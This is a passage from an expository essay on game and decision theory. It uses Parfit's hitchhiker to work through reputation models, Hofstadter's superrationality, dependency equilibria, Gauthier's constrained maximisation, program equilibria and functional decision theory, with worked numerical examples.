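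The desert also differs from the chain store in how doubt affects reputation. A rival who doubts that the store is strong enters, and the store can improve its reputation by fighting him. The hitchhiker gets no such chance, because a driver who doubts him leaves him behind and learns nothing. If the seventeenth driver in the table refuses, *p* stays at 1.2% while the next driver needs 3.7%, so nobody picks him up again. A committed payer has a 70% chance of losing his last four lifts this way.

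### What patience guarantees

The folk theorem allows drivers to refuse a patient hitchhiker forever simply because they all expect him to default. Uncertainty about his type can rule this out. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) consider the long-lived player's "Stackelberg strategy", the pure strategy he would most like to commit to. If his opponents give any positive probability to his being a type who always plays it, then in every equilibrium his payoff exceeds a bound that approaches what commitment would earn him as his discount factor approaches 1.

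For the hitchhiker, the Stackelberg strategy is to pay every time, which earns him 7 per trip. A short calculation shows why such a guarantee might hold. Suppose later drivers somehow learn whether he would have paid on each trip, even when he got no lift. A driver refuses only if she thinks the chance of payment is below 1/3. When drivers then learn that he would have paid, Bayes's rule divides *p* by that chance, so *p* more than triples. Starting from 1%, it passes 3%, 9%, 27% and then 81%, and no driver refuses him once it is above 1/3. A man who would always pay therefore loses at most four lifts. With a discount factor of 0.99, missing four lifts at the start would reduce his average payoff per trip from 7 to about 6.7.

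The guarantee covers only his payoff, so we can infer little from it about how he behaves. Li and Pei show that a patient player may take the commitment action far less than always, even though he could secure the commitment payoff by always taking it. With the payoffs here, their lower limit is that he pays on 7/27 of trips, or about 26%. At that limit, he would get a lift on seven trips in nine and pay for a third of those lifts. His average payoff would still be 7, but the drivers would only break even.

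### When nobody sees what he would have done

In the desert, drivers don't learn whether a man they refused would have paid. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying for this kind of case, because when the two sides don't choose simultaneously, different strategies of the long-lived player can look identical to everyone watching.

Suppose 70% of hitchhikers always default, whatever the incentives, 20% are opportunists and 10% are committed payers. Even if every opportunist intended to pay, a driver would expect payment with probability 0.3, so she refuses. The next driver learns nothing from this and refuses too. An opportunist in this population therefore never gets a lift, in every equilibrium and however patient he is. If drivers could see what the hitchhikers they refused would have done, he could show that he was ready to pay and would lose at most two lifts.

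Without the habitual defaulters, his prospects depend on which equilibria we take seriously. Suppose *p* is 1%, everyone else is an opportunist, and drivers always refuse because they expect opportunists to default. This is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, but Kreps and Wilson use a stricter standard, under which each plan must make sense in every situation where someone might have to carry it out. The all-refusing equilibrium fails that test, though the argument depends on a driver stopping by mistake. If the man then paid, his payment would prove him a committed payer, and later drivers should stop for him. A patient opportunist would therefore have paid as well.

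In *When is Reputation Bad?*, Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) study a wider class of games in which the short-lived players may decline to take part. They conclude that the long-lived player's payoff can fall below the commitment level because his choice is hidden. They also describe a weaker guarantee from Fudenberg and Levine's later work, which allows the short-lived players to be wrong about him as long as nothing they observe contradicts their beliefs. It guarantees the hitchhiker a payoff of only 0, because a driver who wrongly expects him to default and drives on will never discover the mistake.

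### The honest mechanic

Caring about his reputation may even make a long-lived player worse off. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which the wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade. Ely and colleagues illustrate it with a car mechanic. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic likes to do the right repair, but there is a small chance that the mechanic is a bad type who replaces every engine. Customers see which repairs earlier customers got, but not whether those repairs were necessary.

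Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to a customer and the wrong one leaves her 2 worse off, so she goes to the mechanic only if the chance of the right repair is at least 2/3. Suppose also that a bad mechanic always replaces the engine, while an honest one always does the right repair, which is a new engine half the time. She then goes as long as the chance that he is bad is at most 2/3. Each new engine doubles the odds that he is bad. If the chance starts at 10%, it reaches 64% after four new engines in a row, and a fifth would raise it to 78% and drive everyone away.

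Suppose the fifth car does need a new engine. A tune-up would be useless to this customer, but it would prove that the mechanic is not the bad type, so a patient mechanic does the tune-up. Customers foresee this and stay away after four engine replacements. The same temptation then arises after three, and so on back to the beginning. As the mechanic becomes more patient, the most he can earn in equilibrium falls towards 0.

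Ely and colleagues show that the problem persists even if customers also learn whether the repair worked, unless that information is perfectly accurate. It disappears if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic is committed to honest repairs. Ely and Välimäki find that such losses can be avoided when all the parties have long-run objectives. A customer who will come back has some reason to risk a visit, much like the driver who gave a defaulter three lifts.

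Like the mechanic, the hitchhiker can't produce new evidence about himself once people refuse to deal with him. But a correctly recorded payment can't look like a default, so an honest hitchhiker gains nothing by treating a driver badly. Errors in the record alone wouldn't change this, since defaulting would only make his record worse. To gain from treating a driver badly, he would also need a way to look reliable at the driver's expense, such as spending the fare on a bribe to whoever keeps the list of defaulters.

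### Drivers with short memories

Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee relied on opponents who can see a long history. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2023) studies a patient seller who may be a committed type that always works hard. Each customer sees only how often he shirked in his last *K* sales, not the order of those sales or how long he has been in business. Pei finds that a sufficiently patient seller still gets at least his commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if *K* is 1.

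The proof relies on a seller never wanting to run down his reputation and later rebuild it. This holds if working hard is less burdensome for him when customers trust him. Rebuilding means working hard while trust is low and the work is more burdensome. If that is worthwhile, working hard should also have been worthwhile earlier, when trust was high and the work was less burdensome.

This is only the intuition, because his choices also affect how later customers treat him. The full proof considers a seller one sale away from a clean record and shows that cleaning it and then shirking again is not his best option. He could do better either by shirking immediately or by keeping exactly one lapse on his record, which always looks the same to customers who can't see when it happened.

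A seller who shirks with a clean record never has a clean record again, so he can do this only once. A customer who sees a clean record can therefore be nearly certain that the seller will work hard for her.

Longer memories can make customers worse off, and the same is true of drivers. If a man defaults on every second trip, a driver who sees his last two trips finds one payment and one default, but can't tell which came first. She expects him to pay with probability 1/2, which is above the 1/3 that makes stopping worthwhile, so she stops. He averages 8.5 per trip, compared with 7 if he always paid, and drivers average 0.5 instead of 2. This wouldn't work on drivers who see only his last trip and refuse him if he defaulted on it.

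Pei shows that customers who need a probability *x* of hard work do almost as well as possible in every equilibrium only if *K* is below a cutoff, which is 1/(1 − *x*) rounded up to a whole number. With *x* = 1/3 the cutoff is 2, so only a memory of one trip is short enough. A driver whose costs were 90% of the fare would need *x* = 0.9, and memories of up to nine trips would be short enough.

These results may not fully apply to the hitchhiker. He has to give up 3 to keep his word if drivers trust him, but owes nothing if they refuse him, whereas the seller's effort costs less when customers trust him. When Pei instead makes effort at least as costly with trust as without it, the argument about rebuilding fails. A patient seller may then exploit his reputation and restore it, and in some equilibria he can get less than his commitment payoff. According to Pei, such cycles occur in all stationary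 equilibria of a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz, where effort costs more under trust and customers see the exact order of recent acts. A seller in these models can restore his reputation only because he can still make an effort for customers who don't trust him, while a refused hitchhiker has no fare to pay and so no chance to keep his word.

### Ways back

A defaulter who can't get a lift might wait for drivers to forget. If drivers look only at his last few trips, they will eventually no longer see the default. Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, explains that this may not be enough, because a partner who finds no news about someone can infer that the previous partner turned him down, and so that there was bad news earlier. In the desert, a man with no recent lifts was probably refused by earlier drivers. Forgetting helps him only if drivers can't tell him from a newcomer.

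Levine's model is about a long-lived player who can still do something honest while nobody is dealing with him, though others may not notice. The hitchhiker could look up an old driver in town and pay what he owes her. Suppose that each such attempt costs him 3, that later drivers hear about it with probability π, and that they will trust him from then on if they do. The lifts he regains are worth 7δ/(1 − δ) to him today, so the attempt is worthwhile if

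π × 7δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3.

He should pay the old debt if the chance that drivers hear that he paid is at least 5% when δ = 0.9, or at least 43% when δ = 0.5. But if drivers still trusted him, he would go on paying at either discount factor, because keeping a good record requires only δ ≥ 0.3.

Levine calls the range between those two conditions a reputation trap. In it, two men with the same patience and the same wants behave differently because of something that happened long ago. The man with a good record pays to protect it, while the man with a bad record would default if anyone stopped, so drivers are right to refuse him. For part of this range, the trap is the only equilibrium. A very patient man escapes as long as π is above zero, but patience can't help him if nobody hears of anything he does between lifts.

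Levine also allows a new person to take over the role from time to time without anybody noticing. Very occasionally the newcomer is honest whatever the incentives, and once others find this out, his ordinary successors have a good reputation worth keeping. The other possibility is that everyone comes to expect honesty from a certain date, which would make the expectation come true. Levine excludes this because it requires everyone to agree on exactly when events in the distant past happened.

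A defaulter could also offer more money. In the example with reliable and unreliable hitchhikers, a driver expects a man with one default to pay 28% of the time, so a fare of 3.6 instead of 3 would cover her cost of 1. The lift is worth 10 to him, so he would gladly promise the higher fare. This works if his chance of paying doesn't depend on the amount. An opportunist would be more tempted to keep the larger fare. Even if drivers excluded defaulters for ever, he would need a discount factor of 0.36 to pay it, compared with 0.30 for a fare of 3.

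All of these remedies assume a driver who judges the hitchhiker by what he has done. A driver who can also read his present intentions, even poorly, has evidence that doesn't depend on an earlier lift. Suppose she looks at the man with one default and judges correctly 60% of the time whether he will pay, with the same accuracy for men who will and men who won't. If he seems honest to her, the chance that he will pay rises from 28% to about 37%, which is enough for her to stop, and an accuracy of 57% would also be enough. But this helps him only if he is likely to pay when he gets to town, and a selfish man with no later lifts to protect still needs a reason to pay.

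## When does superrational reasoning support cooperation, and what does a defection do to it?

A selfish hitchhiker with no future lifts at stake might try to justify paying on the grounds that other people reason much as he does. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known argument of this kind, about a Prisoner's Dilemma that people play only once, where nobody has a record to consult or protect.

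### Twenty letters

In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, Hofstadter (1983) describes a letter he sent to twenty friends. Each had to reply C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and that reply was their move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector who met a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each person would earn $57 if all twenty sent C, and $19 if all sent D.

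Hofstadter hoped that they would all send C, for these reasons:

1. Every player is rational and chooses by reasoning alone.
2. Every player knows this about the others, knows that they know it, and so on.
3. They all face the same problem.
4. A valid argument convinces every rational person, so if reasoning settles the problem, they will all send the same letter.
5. The only possible outcomes are therefore all C and all D.
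6. Each player prefers $57 to $19, so each should send C.

He calls people who reason this way, and who count on each other to do so, *superrational*. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* traces the basic argument back to a 1977 article by Davis.

Fourteen of the friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the cooperators had their own reasons, such as Charles Brenner, who was concerned about his reputation and didn't want to go on record as a defector in an international journal. The result suggests that twenty bright people given the same letter don't necessarily reason alike, but it doesn't refute Hofstadter's argument, which is about what people should do if its premises hold.

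### What the causal theorist rejects

Sidney Nagel, one of the defectors, said that his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the other letters as fixed. If they are fixed, D earns $2 more than C from each cooperator and $1 more from each defector.

A causal theorist can accept that all the letters will be the same and still reject the last step. On this view, "we will all send the same letter" is a prediction, and a player can't make the others send C by sending C himself.

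Hofstadter replies that he isn't claiming any such influence. A schoolgirl who divides 507 by 13 can be sure that a boy in another state will also get 39. If she first writes 49 and then corrects it, she concludes that she was wrong about the boy's answer, not that it has changed. Likewise, a player who decides on C should conclude that the other envelopes contain C, even if they are already sealed on the table.

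The comparison supports the claim that the answers will match, but it doesn't help much with the last step, where a player chooses between all C and all D by asking which he prefers. The schoolgirl doesn't arrive at 39 by asking which answer she would like everyone to give. And if reason has only one answer to the dilemma, then one of those outcomes was never possible, so it is unclear why the player may choose this way.

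In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn (2007) raises a related objection to Davis's version. If the correct theory of rationality tells everyone to defect, rational players will still all make the same choice. Spohn agrees that cooperation can be rational, but he thinks the argument takes this for granted. A follower of EDT can supply the missing reason, because he treats sending C as evidence that the other letters say C too. The disagreement over the last step is then the familiar one between EDT and CDT.

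### How likely must a match be?

A follower of EDT doesn't need to be certain that the choices will match. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of the dilemma in which two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors get $1,000 each. A lone defector gets $1,001,000, and the other player gets nothing. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob's choice will match hers with probability *m*, whichever choice she makes. She then expects

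- *m* × $1,000,000 from cooperating, and
- *m* × $1,000 + (1 − *m*) × $1,001,000 from defecting.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *m* ≥ 0.5005, the same threshold as for the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the condition is 3*m* ≥ *m* + 5(1 − *m*), or *m* ≥ 5/7 (about 0.71).

The value of *m* must be the same whichever choice Ann makes. If 90% of people defect and they all choose independently, any two of them will match 82% of the time, but Ann's choice is no evidence about Bob's. The case for cooperating depends on how much more likely Bob is to cooperate if she cooperates than if she defects. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, cooperating costs her $1,000 whatever he does, and his cooperation is worth $1,000,000 to her, so a difference of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

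### What a known defection changes

Suppose there is an even chance that Bob is *like-minded*, meaning that he makes the same choice as Ann 99% of the time. If he isn't, then as far as she can tell, he is equally likely to match her choice or not. Then *m* is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745, and she cooperates with either set of payoffs.

Now Ann learns that Bob once defected against someone she would have cooperated with. A like-minded person would do this 1% of the time, and anyone else would do it half the time. By Bayes's rule, the chance that Bob is like-minded falls to about 2%. The table also covers acts towards a known defector, meaning someone Ann would have defected against herself.

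| What Ann learns about Bob | Chance he is like-minded | *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.745 |
| He defected once against a cooperator | 2% | 0.510 |
| He defected twice against cooperators | 0.04% | 0.5002 |
| He defected once against a known defector | 66% | 0.826 |
| He cooperated once with a known defector | 2% | 0.510 |

With Hofstadter's payoffs, one defection by Bob against a cooperator is enough to make Ann defect, but with a million dollars at stake, it takes two. When Bob defects against a known defector, he does what Ann would have done, so she has more reason to cooperate with him. If he cooperates with a known defector, he may be kinder than she is, but he doesn't seem to reason as she does. She then loses her superrational reason to cooperate with him under Hofstadter's payoffs, but still has one with a million dollars at stake.

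A bare count of someone's defections can therefore be misleading. The hitchhiker's record does not have this problem, because he can default only after a driver has given him a lift. A driver's record would need to show whether she refused a known defaulter or somebody who had always paid.

A past defection is also only indirect evidence about how Bob reasons today. If he defected before he heard of Hofstadter's argument and now accepts it, Ann should give the old defection less weight.

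Reliable news about what the others are choosing this time is more damaging. Oesterheld imagines a game in which twenty participants mail in their choices. Cooperating gives each of the others $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. A postal worker who can predict the replies almost perfectly tells one participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The participant's own choice is now almost no evidence about theirs, so he defects too. Oesterheld points out that the participant would have the same reason to defect if told that everyone else had cooperated. If the postal worker talks to all of them, nearly everyone defects, although each would gladly have committed beforehand to ignoring the news.

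### Different choices, one after the other

The hitchhiker in town already knows that the driver stopped, whereas the players in Hofstadter's example must choose without knowing what the others chose.

The hitchhiker and the driver also face different choices, so it isn't clear what it would mean for their choices to match. Calling both stopping and paying "cooperating" doesn't give them a common reason. She stops because she expects a fare, but he can expect nothing more from her once he is in town. Oesterheld observes that if someone acts purely for a certain reason, this is no evidence about what people who don't share that reason will do.

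We could try to restore the symmetry by having both people choose before they know their roles. Suppose each is equally likely to be the hitchhiker or the driver, and each picks a rule that covers both roles. They now face the same problem, so Hofstadter's argument applies to their choice of rule.

| Rule that both follow | As hitchhiker | As driver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
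| Stop as driver, pay as hitchhiker | 7 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Stop as driver, default as hitchhiker | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |

This gives them a good reason to stop but no reason to pay. The fare only moves 3 units from one role to the other, so before they know their roles, it makes no difference to them.

Two people who are not certain to pick the same rule should prefer not to pay. Suppose the other person follows the same rule with probability *r*, and his rule is otherwise independent. Being willing to pay loses 3 as a hitchhiker and gains an extra 3 as a driver only with probability *r*, so it loses (3 − 3*r*)/2 on average. Being willing to stop loses 1 as a driver and brings a lift worth 10 as a hitchhiker with probability *r*, so it is worthwhile when *r* is at least 0.1. For any *r* between 0.1 and 1, the two would do best to give each other free lifts.

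Paying can still be the better rule if money is worth more to the driver than to the hitchhiker. Suppose she needs fuel, so a fare that costs him 3 is worth 4 to her. Two people who pay then average 5 instead of 4.5, and paying remains the better rule as long as *r* is at least 3/4. Paying is also better if the driver can tell which rule the hitchhiker follows and refuses to drive those who would default. But then he has a reason to pay because she can tell which rule he follows, whether or not she reasons as he does.

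The hitchhiker might also abandon the rule once he knows his role. Hofstadter discusses this problem for a game in which twenty people may each send a telegram, and someone wins a prize only if he is the only one to send one. The superrational plan is for everyone to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular face comes up. A player whose roll goes against him is tempted to send one anyway. Hofstadter replies that a player who does so never really decided to abide by the die. That is a reasonable account of what it means to adopt a rule, but it doesn't give a man in town with the fare in his pocket a reason to follow one. Oesterheld argues that we should do whatever we would have bound ourselves to do before learning our situation, which is the idea behind updateless decision theory. He mentions Parfit's hitchhiker as a case where similar reasoning applies.

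### Partners who want different things

Oesterheld is mainly interested in agents who differ far more than a driver and a hitchhiker do, and who live in distant parts of the universe and can never affect each other. For example, one agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering is left. She can add 1 unit to what she values or 100 units to what others value. Somewhere else, a lover of art has run out of useful things to do for art but could easily relieve a lot of suffering. If the two reason alike, each should expect the other to be more likely to help if she herself helps.

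They share the rule that you should help others with their aims when you lose little and they gain a lot. Even a weak correlation between agents' choices can support cooperation if there are enough agents. If Ann's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect ten million more cooperators. In the postal worker's game there are only 19 others, so giving up the $5 is worthwhile only if it makes each of them at least about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate.

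In the desert, this rule favours giving lifts, which cost the driver 1 and are worth 10 to the hitchhiker. It doesn't favour paying, which transfers 3 from the hitchhiker to the driver.

He also can't gain by adding an exception for himself. Oesterheld considers a player called Dennis who proposes that everybody except people named Dennis should cooperate. The other players have no reason to adopt this rule, and a player called Dana who reasons the same way will make an exception for Dana. Likewise, a man who never drives may like the rule "drivers stop and hitchhikers keep their money", but a driver who reasons as selfishly will favour a rule that suits drivers.

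Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. For example, if a driver knows that the hitchhiker failed to pay for nine of his last ten lifts, her own willingness to stop will hardly change what she expects of him.

### Equilibria with dependent choices

Spohn's alternative to the mirror argument does not require the players to be in the same position. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player treats the other's choice as independent of his own. In a *dependency equilibrium*, a joint probability distribution covers both choices, and it may link them. Each player works out the expected utility of each act using the probabilities of the other's choices given that act. The distribution is an equilibrium if every act with positive probability is at least as good, by this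 measure, as any alternative. (Spohn takes a limit to deal with acts that have probability zero.)

In Spohn's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. For any *x* from 0 to 1, there is an equilibrium in which Bob cooperates with probability (1 + *x*)/2 if Ann cooperates and *x*/2 if she defects. Her expected utility is 1 + *x* either way, and the same holds for Bob. They both defect at *x* = 0 and both cooperate at *x* = 1, so the theory allows cooperation but does not require it.

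Spohn also proves that any pair of acts is a dependency equilibrium if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. This covers the hitchhiker. If he plans to default and the driver refuses him, that is a Nash equilibrium in which both get 0, and both prefer a lift with payment. For him, planning to pay is at least as good as planning to default if

7 × P(she stops | he plans to pay) ≥ 10 × P(she stops | he plans to default).

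If the driver would certainly stop for a hitchhiker who plans to pay, the condition requires her to stop at most 70% of the time for one who plans to default. But it applies only if he chooses a plan before he knows whether she has stopped. Once he is in town, the probability that she stopped is 1 whichever plan he chooses, so the condition fails. Another paper called *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, doesn't extend the concept to games in which one player sees the other's move. It analyses a bargaining game of that kind as if the moves were simultaneous, and acknowledges that this slightly misrepresents the game.

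They also argue that it is not magical thinking to treat people's choices as dependent on each other. Two things can be correlated because they have a common cause. People's choices come from their beliefs and desires, and one person's beliefs and desires may have influenced another's earlier. Their example is a pair of criminals who worked together for years before the police put them in separate cells. In the desert, a plausible common cause is the hitchhiker's state of mind, which the driver reads at the roadside and which later leads the hitchhiker to pay or default.

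*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses the same concept to study cooperation between players of different types, the situation that interests Oesterheld.

Spohn arrived at this idea through the repeated dilemma. He accepts that backward induction is valid for ideally rational players in a dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, but he can't accept that it makes cooperation irrational. In *A Rationalization of Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, he first suggested that players who see the later rounds as a trap should change what they want in those rounds. He withdrew this suggestion in a longer paper, also called *Dependency Equilibria*, because he no longer saw how to work it out, and turned instead to the single round. If cooperation can be rational in the last round, the first step of backward induction, that rational players defect in that round, fails.

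A defection could still end the cooperation. Spohn says that players are free to break the link between their choices, and that a player who breaks it defects. If Bob defects in round five of twenty, Ann has evidence that the link is broken, and without the link she has no superrational reason to cooperate in round six.

### How readable must a disposition be?

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier links people's choices through their dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does what serves him best at the time. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people he takes to be similarly disposed and defects against the rest. Gauthier assumes people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by chance, but not perfectly.

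Suppose people meet at random and play with Hofstadter's payoffs. Let *f* be the share of constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and cooperate, and otherwise they both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, he takes him for one of his own kind with probability *q*, and is exploited. The two dispositions then earn

- constrained: 1 + 2*fp* − (1 − *f*)*q*
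- straightforward: 1 + 4*fq*

If half the population is constrained, constraint is worthwhile when *p* is at least 2.5 times *q*. If only one person in ten is constrained, *p* must be at least 6.5 times *q*. So if constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time, constraint is still worthwhile when straightforward maximisers fool them up to 36% of the time in the first population, but only up to about 14% in the second.

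A record of defections against cooperators lowers *q* because it exposes some straightforward maximisers. But a clean record doesn't prove that someone is constrained, since a patient straightforward maximiser will also have paid whenever later lifts depended on it.

Only the hitchhiker's disposition has to be readable. Suppose the driver judges correctly with probability *s* whether he would pay, and stops only if she thinks he would. A man who would pay expects 7*s*, and a man who would default expects 10(1 − *s*). Being disposed to pay is therefore better when *s* is at least 10/17, or about 59%. In general the condition is *s* ≥ *V*/(2*V* − *c*), and this threshold is close to one half when the fare *c* is small compared with the lift's value *V*.

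The driver must also have a reason to act on what she sees. If her judgement is 60% accurate, she has one only when between 25% and 43% of hitchhikers would pay. Below that range, even an honest-looking man is too risky to pick up. Above it, she gains by stopping even for men who look dishonest, so defaulters get as many lifts as payers and being disposed to pay no longer brings any advantage. With 90% accuracy, the range is from about 5% to 82%.

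None of this explains why a constrained maximiser should pay once he is in town. His disposition to pay got him the lift, but keeping that disposition now only costs him the fare. Spohn and colleagues object that Gauthier does not make clear when and why someone should be a constrained rather than a straightforward maximiser. Parfit held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to act irrationally, and on that view paying would still be irrational. Gauthier later gave a different defence of keeping one's word.

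### When each can read the other's program

If each party could read the other's disposition perfectly, he could make his choice depend on the other's whole decision rule. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz modelled this in 2004 as a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and chooses for him. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge illustrate the idea with a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

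If Ann and Bob both submit that program, both cooperate. If Bob submits anything else, Ann's program defects, so with Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs he gets at most $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*. A follower of CDT can accept it, because the program he submits causes the other program's choice.

The test for identical text is fragile, since two programs that always make the same choices will defect against each other if they differ by a single space. It also can't work for the hitchhiker and the driver, because they have different choices to make. But the driver's program could instead check what the hitchhiker's program does in town and stop only if that program pays. The hitchhiker then gets 7 and the driver gets 2 if he submits a program that pays, while he gets 0 if he submits one that defaults. The two programs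 don't need to be alike, and the driver has no use for the hitchhiker's record unless his program's choice depends on it.

This solves the problem only if the program she reads is the one that acts in town. A hitchhiker who followed CDT would replace the program after the ride if he could. If he can't, he has committed himself in advance, which the original problem rules out.

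## What does functional decision theory tell a hitchhiker with a record?

Few drivers can read a hitchhiker's program, but some may be able to predict what he will do in town. Under functional decision theory (FDT), such a prediction can give him a reason to pay even if he is already in town and will never need another lift. Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT for one-off dilemmas, but a hitchhiker who has defaulted before must also decide whether to treat those defaults as settled facts or as something that varies with today's choice.

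### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the theory's central idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both work properly, and both are adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too, even though neither affects the other and their designs may differ. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. According to this notion, which Levinstein and Soares (2020) also use in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the results match for logical rather than causal reasons.

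Two things can be correlated without subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's answer would have written something else if the answer had been different.

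According to the reference entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the hitchhiker in the desert uses a model of his own decision procedure to predict what he will do in town. That model and his later choice are a matching pair, like the two calculators. The driver is like the scribe because she reads his prediction from his face without having to work through his reasoning.

### The formula

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, a follower of FDT chooses the act *a* that maximises

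E(*U* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

- *U* is his utility, and E is its average over the possible outcomes.
- *P* is his probability distribution over ways the world might be.
- *G* is a graph of what depends on what, logically as well as causally.
- *x* is what he has observed.
- FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is a variable in his model of the world. It stands for whatever his decision function returns when he has observed *x*.
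- do(…) sets that variable to *a* and recalculates everything that depends on it, leaving the rest alone.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) imagines changing only his physical act and its effects, and takes everything he has observed as given. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) imagines changing the output of his decision function, and uses his observations only to identify which output he is choosing. In town, he is choosing what that function returns for a man who has already had his lift, and the driver's prediction in the desert depended on that output.

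MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, attribute FDT's verdict in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem to this treatment of observations. A version of CDT that did not take its observations as given would also leave the $1,000 behind. In their analysis, logical dependence matters in other cases, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents with identical source code.

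To use the formula, the hitchhiker has to imagine something impossible. If his function returns "pay", its returning "default" is as impossible as 6288 and 1048 adding up to 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nobody has a satisfactory account of this kind of reasoning, and they consider this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. But they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may well be true.

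### How well must the driver read him?

Let *q* be the probability that the driver judges correctly whether he will pay, and suppose she stops only if she expects him to. A follower of FDT then makes the same comparison that showed when a visible disposition to pay is worth having. He should pay when

*q*(*V* − *c*) ≥ (1 − *q*)*V*, or *q* ≥ *V*/(2*V* − *c*).

Paying does better than refusing if the driver's accuracy is above about 0.59 when the lift is worth 10 and the fare is 3, or above about 0.50025 at Yudkowsky and Soares's stakes. A follower of FDT uses this comparison at the cash machine to choose the act itself.

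In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper considers a less perceptive driver, who judges correctly 70% of the time, with the same stakes as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version. Paying is worth 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700, and refusing is worth 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.3 × $0 = −$700,000. So the hitchhiker should pay, although a hitchhiker who would pay still has a 30% chance of dying in the desert.

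### An instantaneous reputation

Topper compares having one's face read to having a reputation. People use someone's past acts to infer how he makes decisions, and a driver who studies a hitchhiker's face is trying to learn the same thing more directly. On this view, planning to default has an "instantaneous reputational cost", because it makes the driver trust the hitchhiker less on this trip.

A numerical example supports the comparison. If the driver predicts the hitchhiker's choice with accuracy *q*, planning to default lowers his chance of a lift from *q* to 1 − *q*. At 70% accuracy and with a lift worth 10, he loses 4 on average. If drivers permanently refuse defaulters, defaulting loses him at least the next lift, which is worth 10δ to him today. With a discount factor δ of 0.4, that is also 4.

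But a bad record harms a hitchhiker only after he defaults, and not at all if that lift was his last. A driver who reads him accurately, however, will refuse him even a last lift if he would default. Once in town, a follower of CDT counts only the later harm. So Topper's comparison may help to explain why a follower of FDT pays, but it gives a follower of CDT no new reason to do so.

### Three kinds of bad record

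Yudkowsky and Soares apply their formula to a hitchhiker with no record. The verdicts below for a hitchhiker who has defaulted before are extrapolated from it, and they do not state these results themselves.

Suppose the hitchhiker will need no lifts after today's. The lift is worth 10 to him, and the driver charges 3. The driver judges correctly nine times in ten whether he will pay, and acts only on that judgement. If nothing in his past depends on today's choice, paying is worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 to him and defaulting is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1.

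If the hitchhiker defaulted when he still followed CDT but has since adopted FDT, he treats those defaults as fixed, because a different function produced them. They would be the same whatever his present function returned. Today's driver is predicting what the new function will return, so the hitchhiker pays.

The driver should disregard the hitchhiker's old defaults only as far as she believes he has changed. If she couldn't read him, she might expect him to pay 90% of the time if he has changed and 20% of the time if he hasn't. She needs a 1/3 chance of payment to break even, so she should stop if she thinks it at least 19% likely that he has changed. His claim to have changed won't settle the question, because everyone with a bad record has a reason to make it.

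It may also matter when he changed. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT advises an agent who can rewrite his own decision procedure to stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any already under way. A man who took this advice on the road into town would pay later drivers who read him, but he wouldn't pay the woman driving him now, because she read him before the change.

He may instead have used the same function all along, but in different circumstances. For example, suppose he refused three times to pay a fare of 1.5 to a driver who stops for everyone and tells nobody. Only the money depended on his choice, so under FDT he was right to keep it. Today the fare and the driver are different, so his function has a different input. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the outputs for different observations are separate variables, and changing one doesn't change the others unless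 the graph connects them. He therefore treats the three defaults as fixed and pays today's larger fare.

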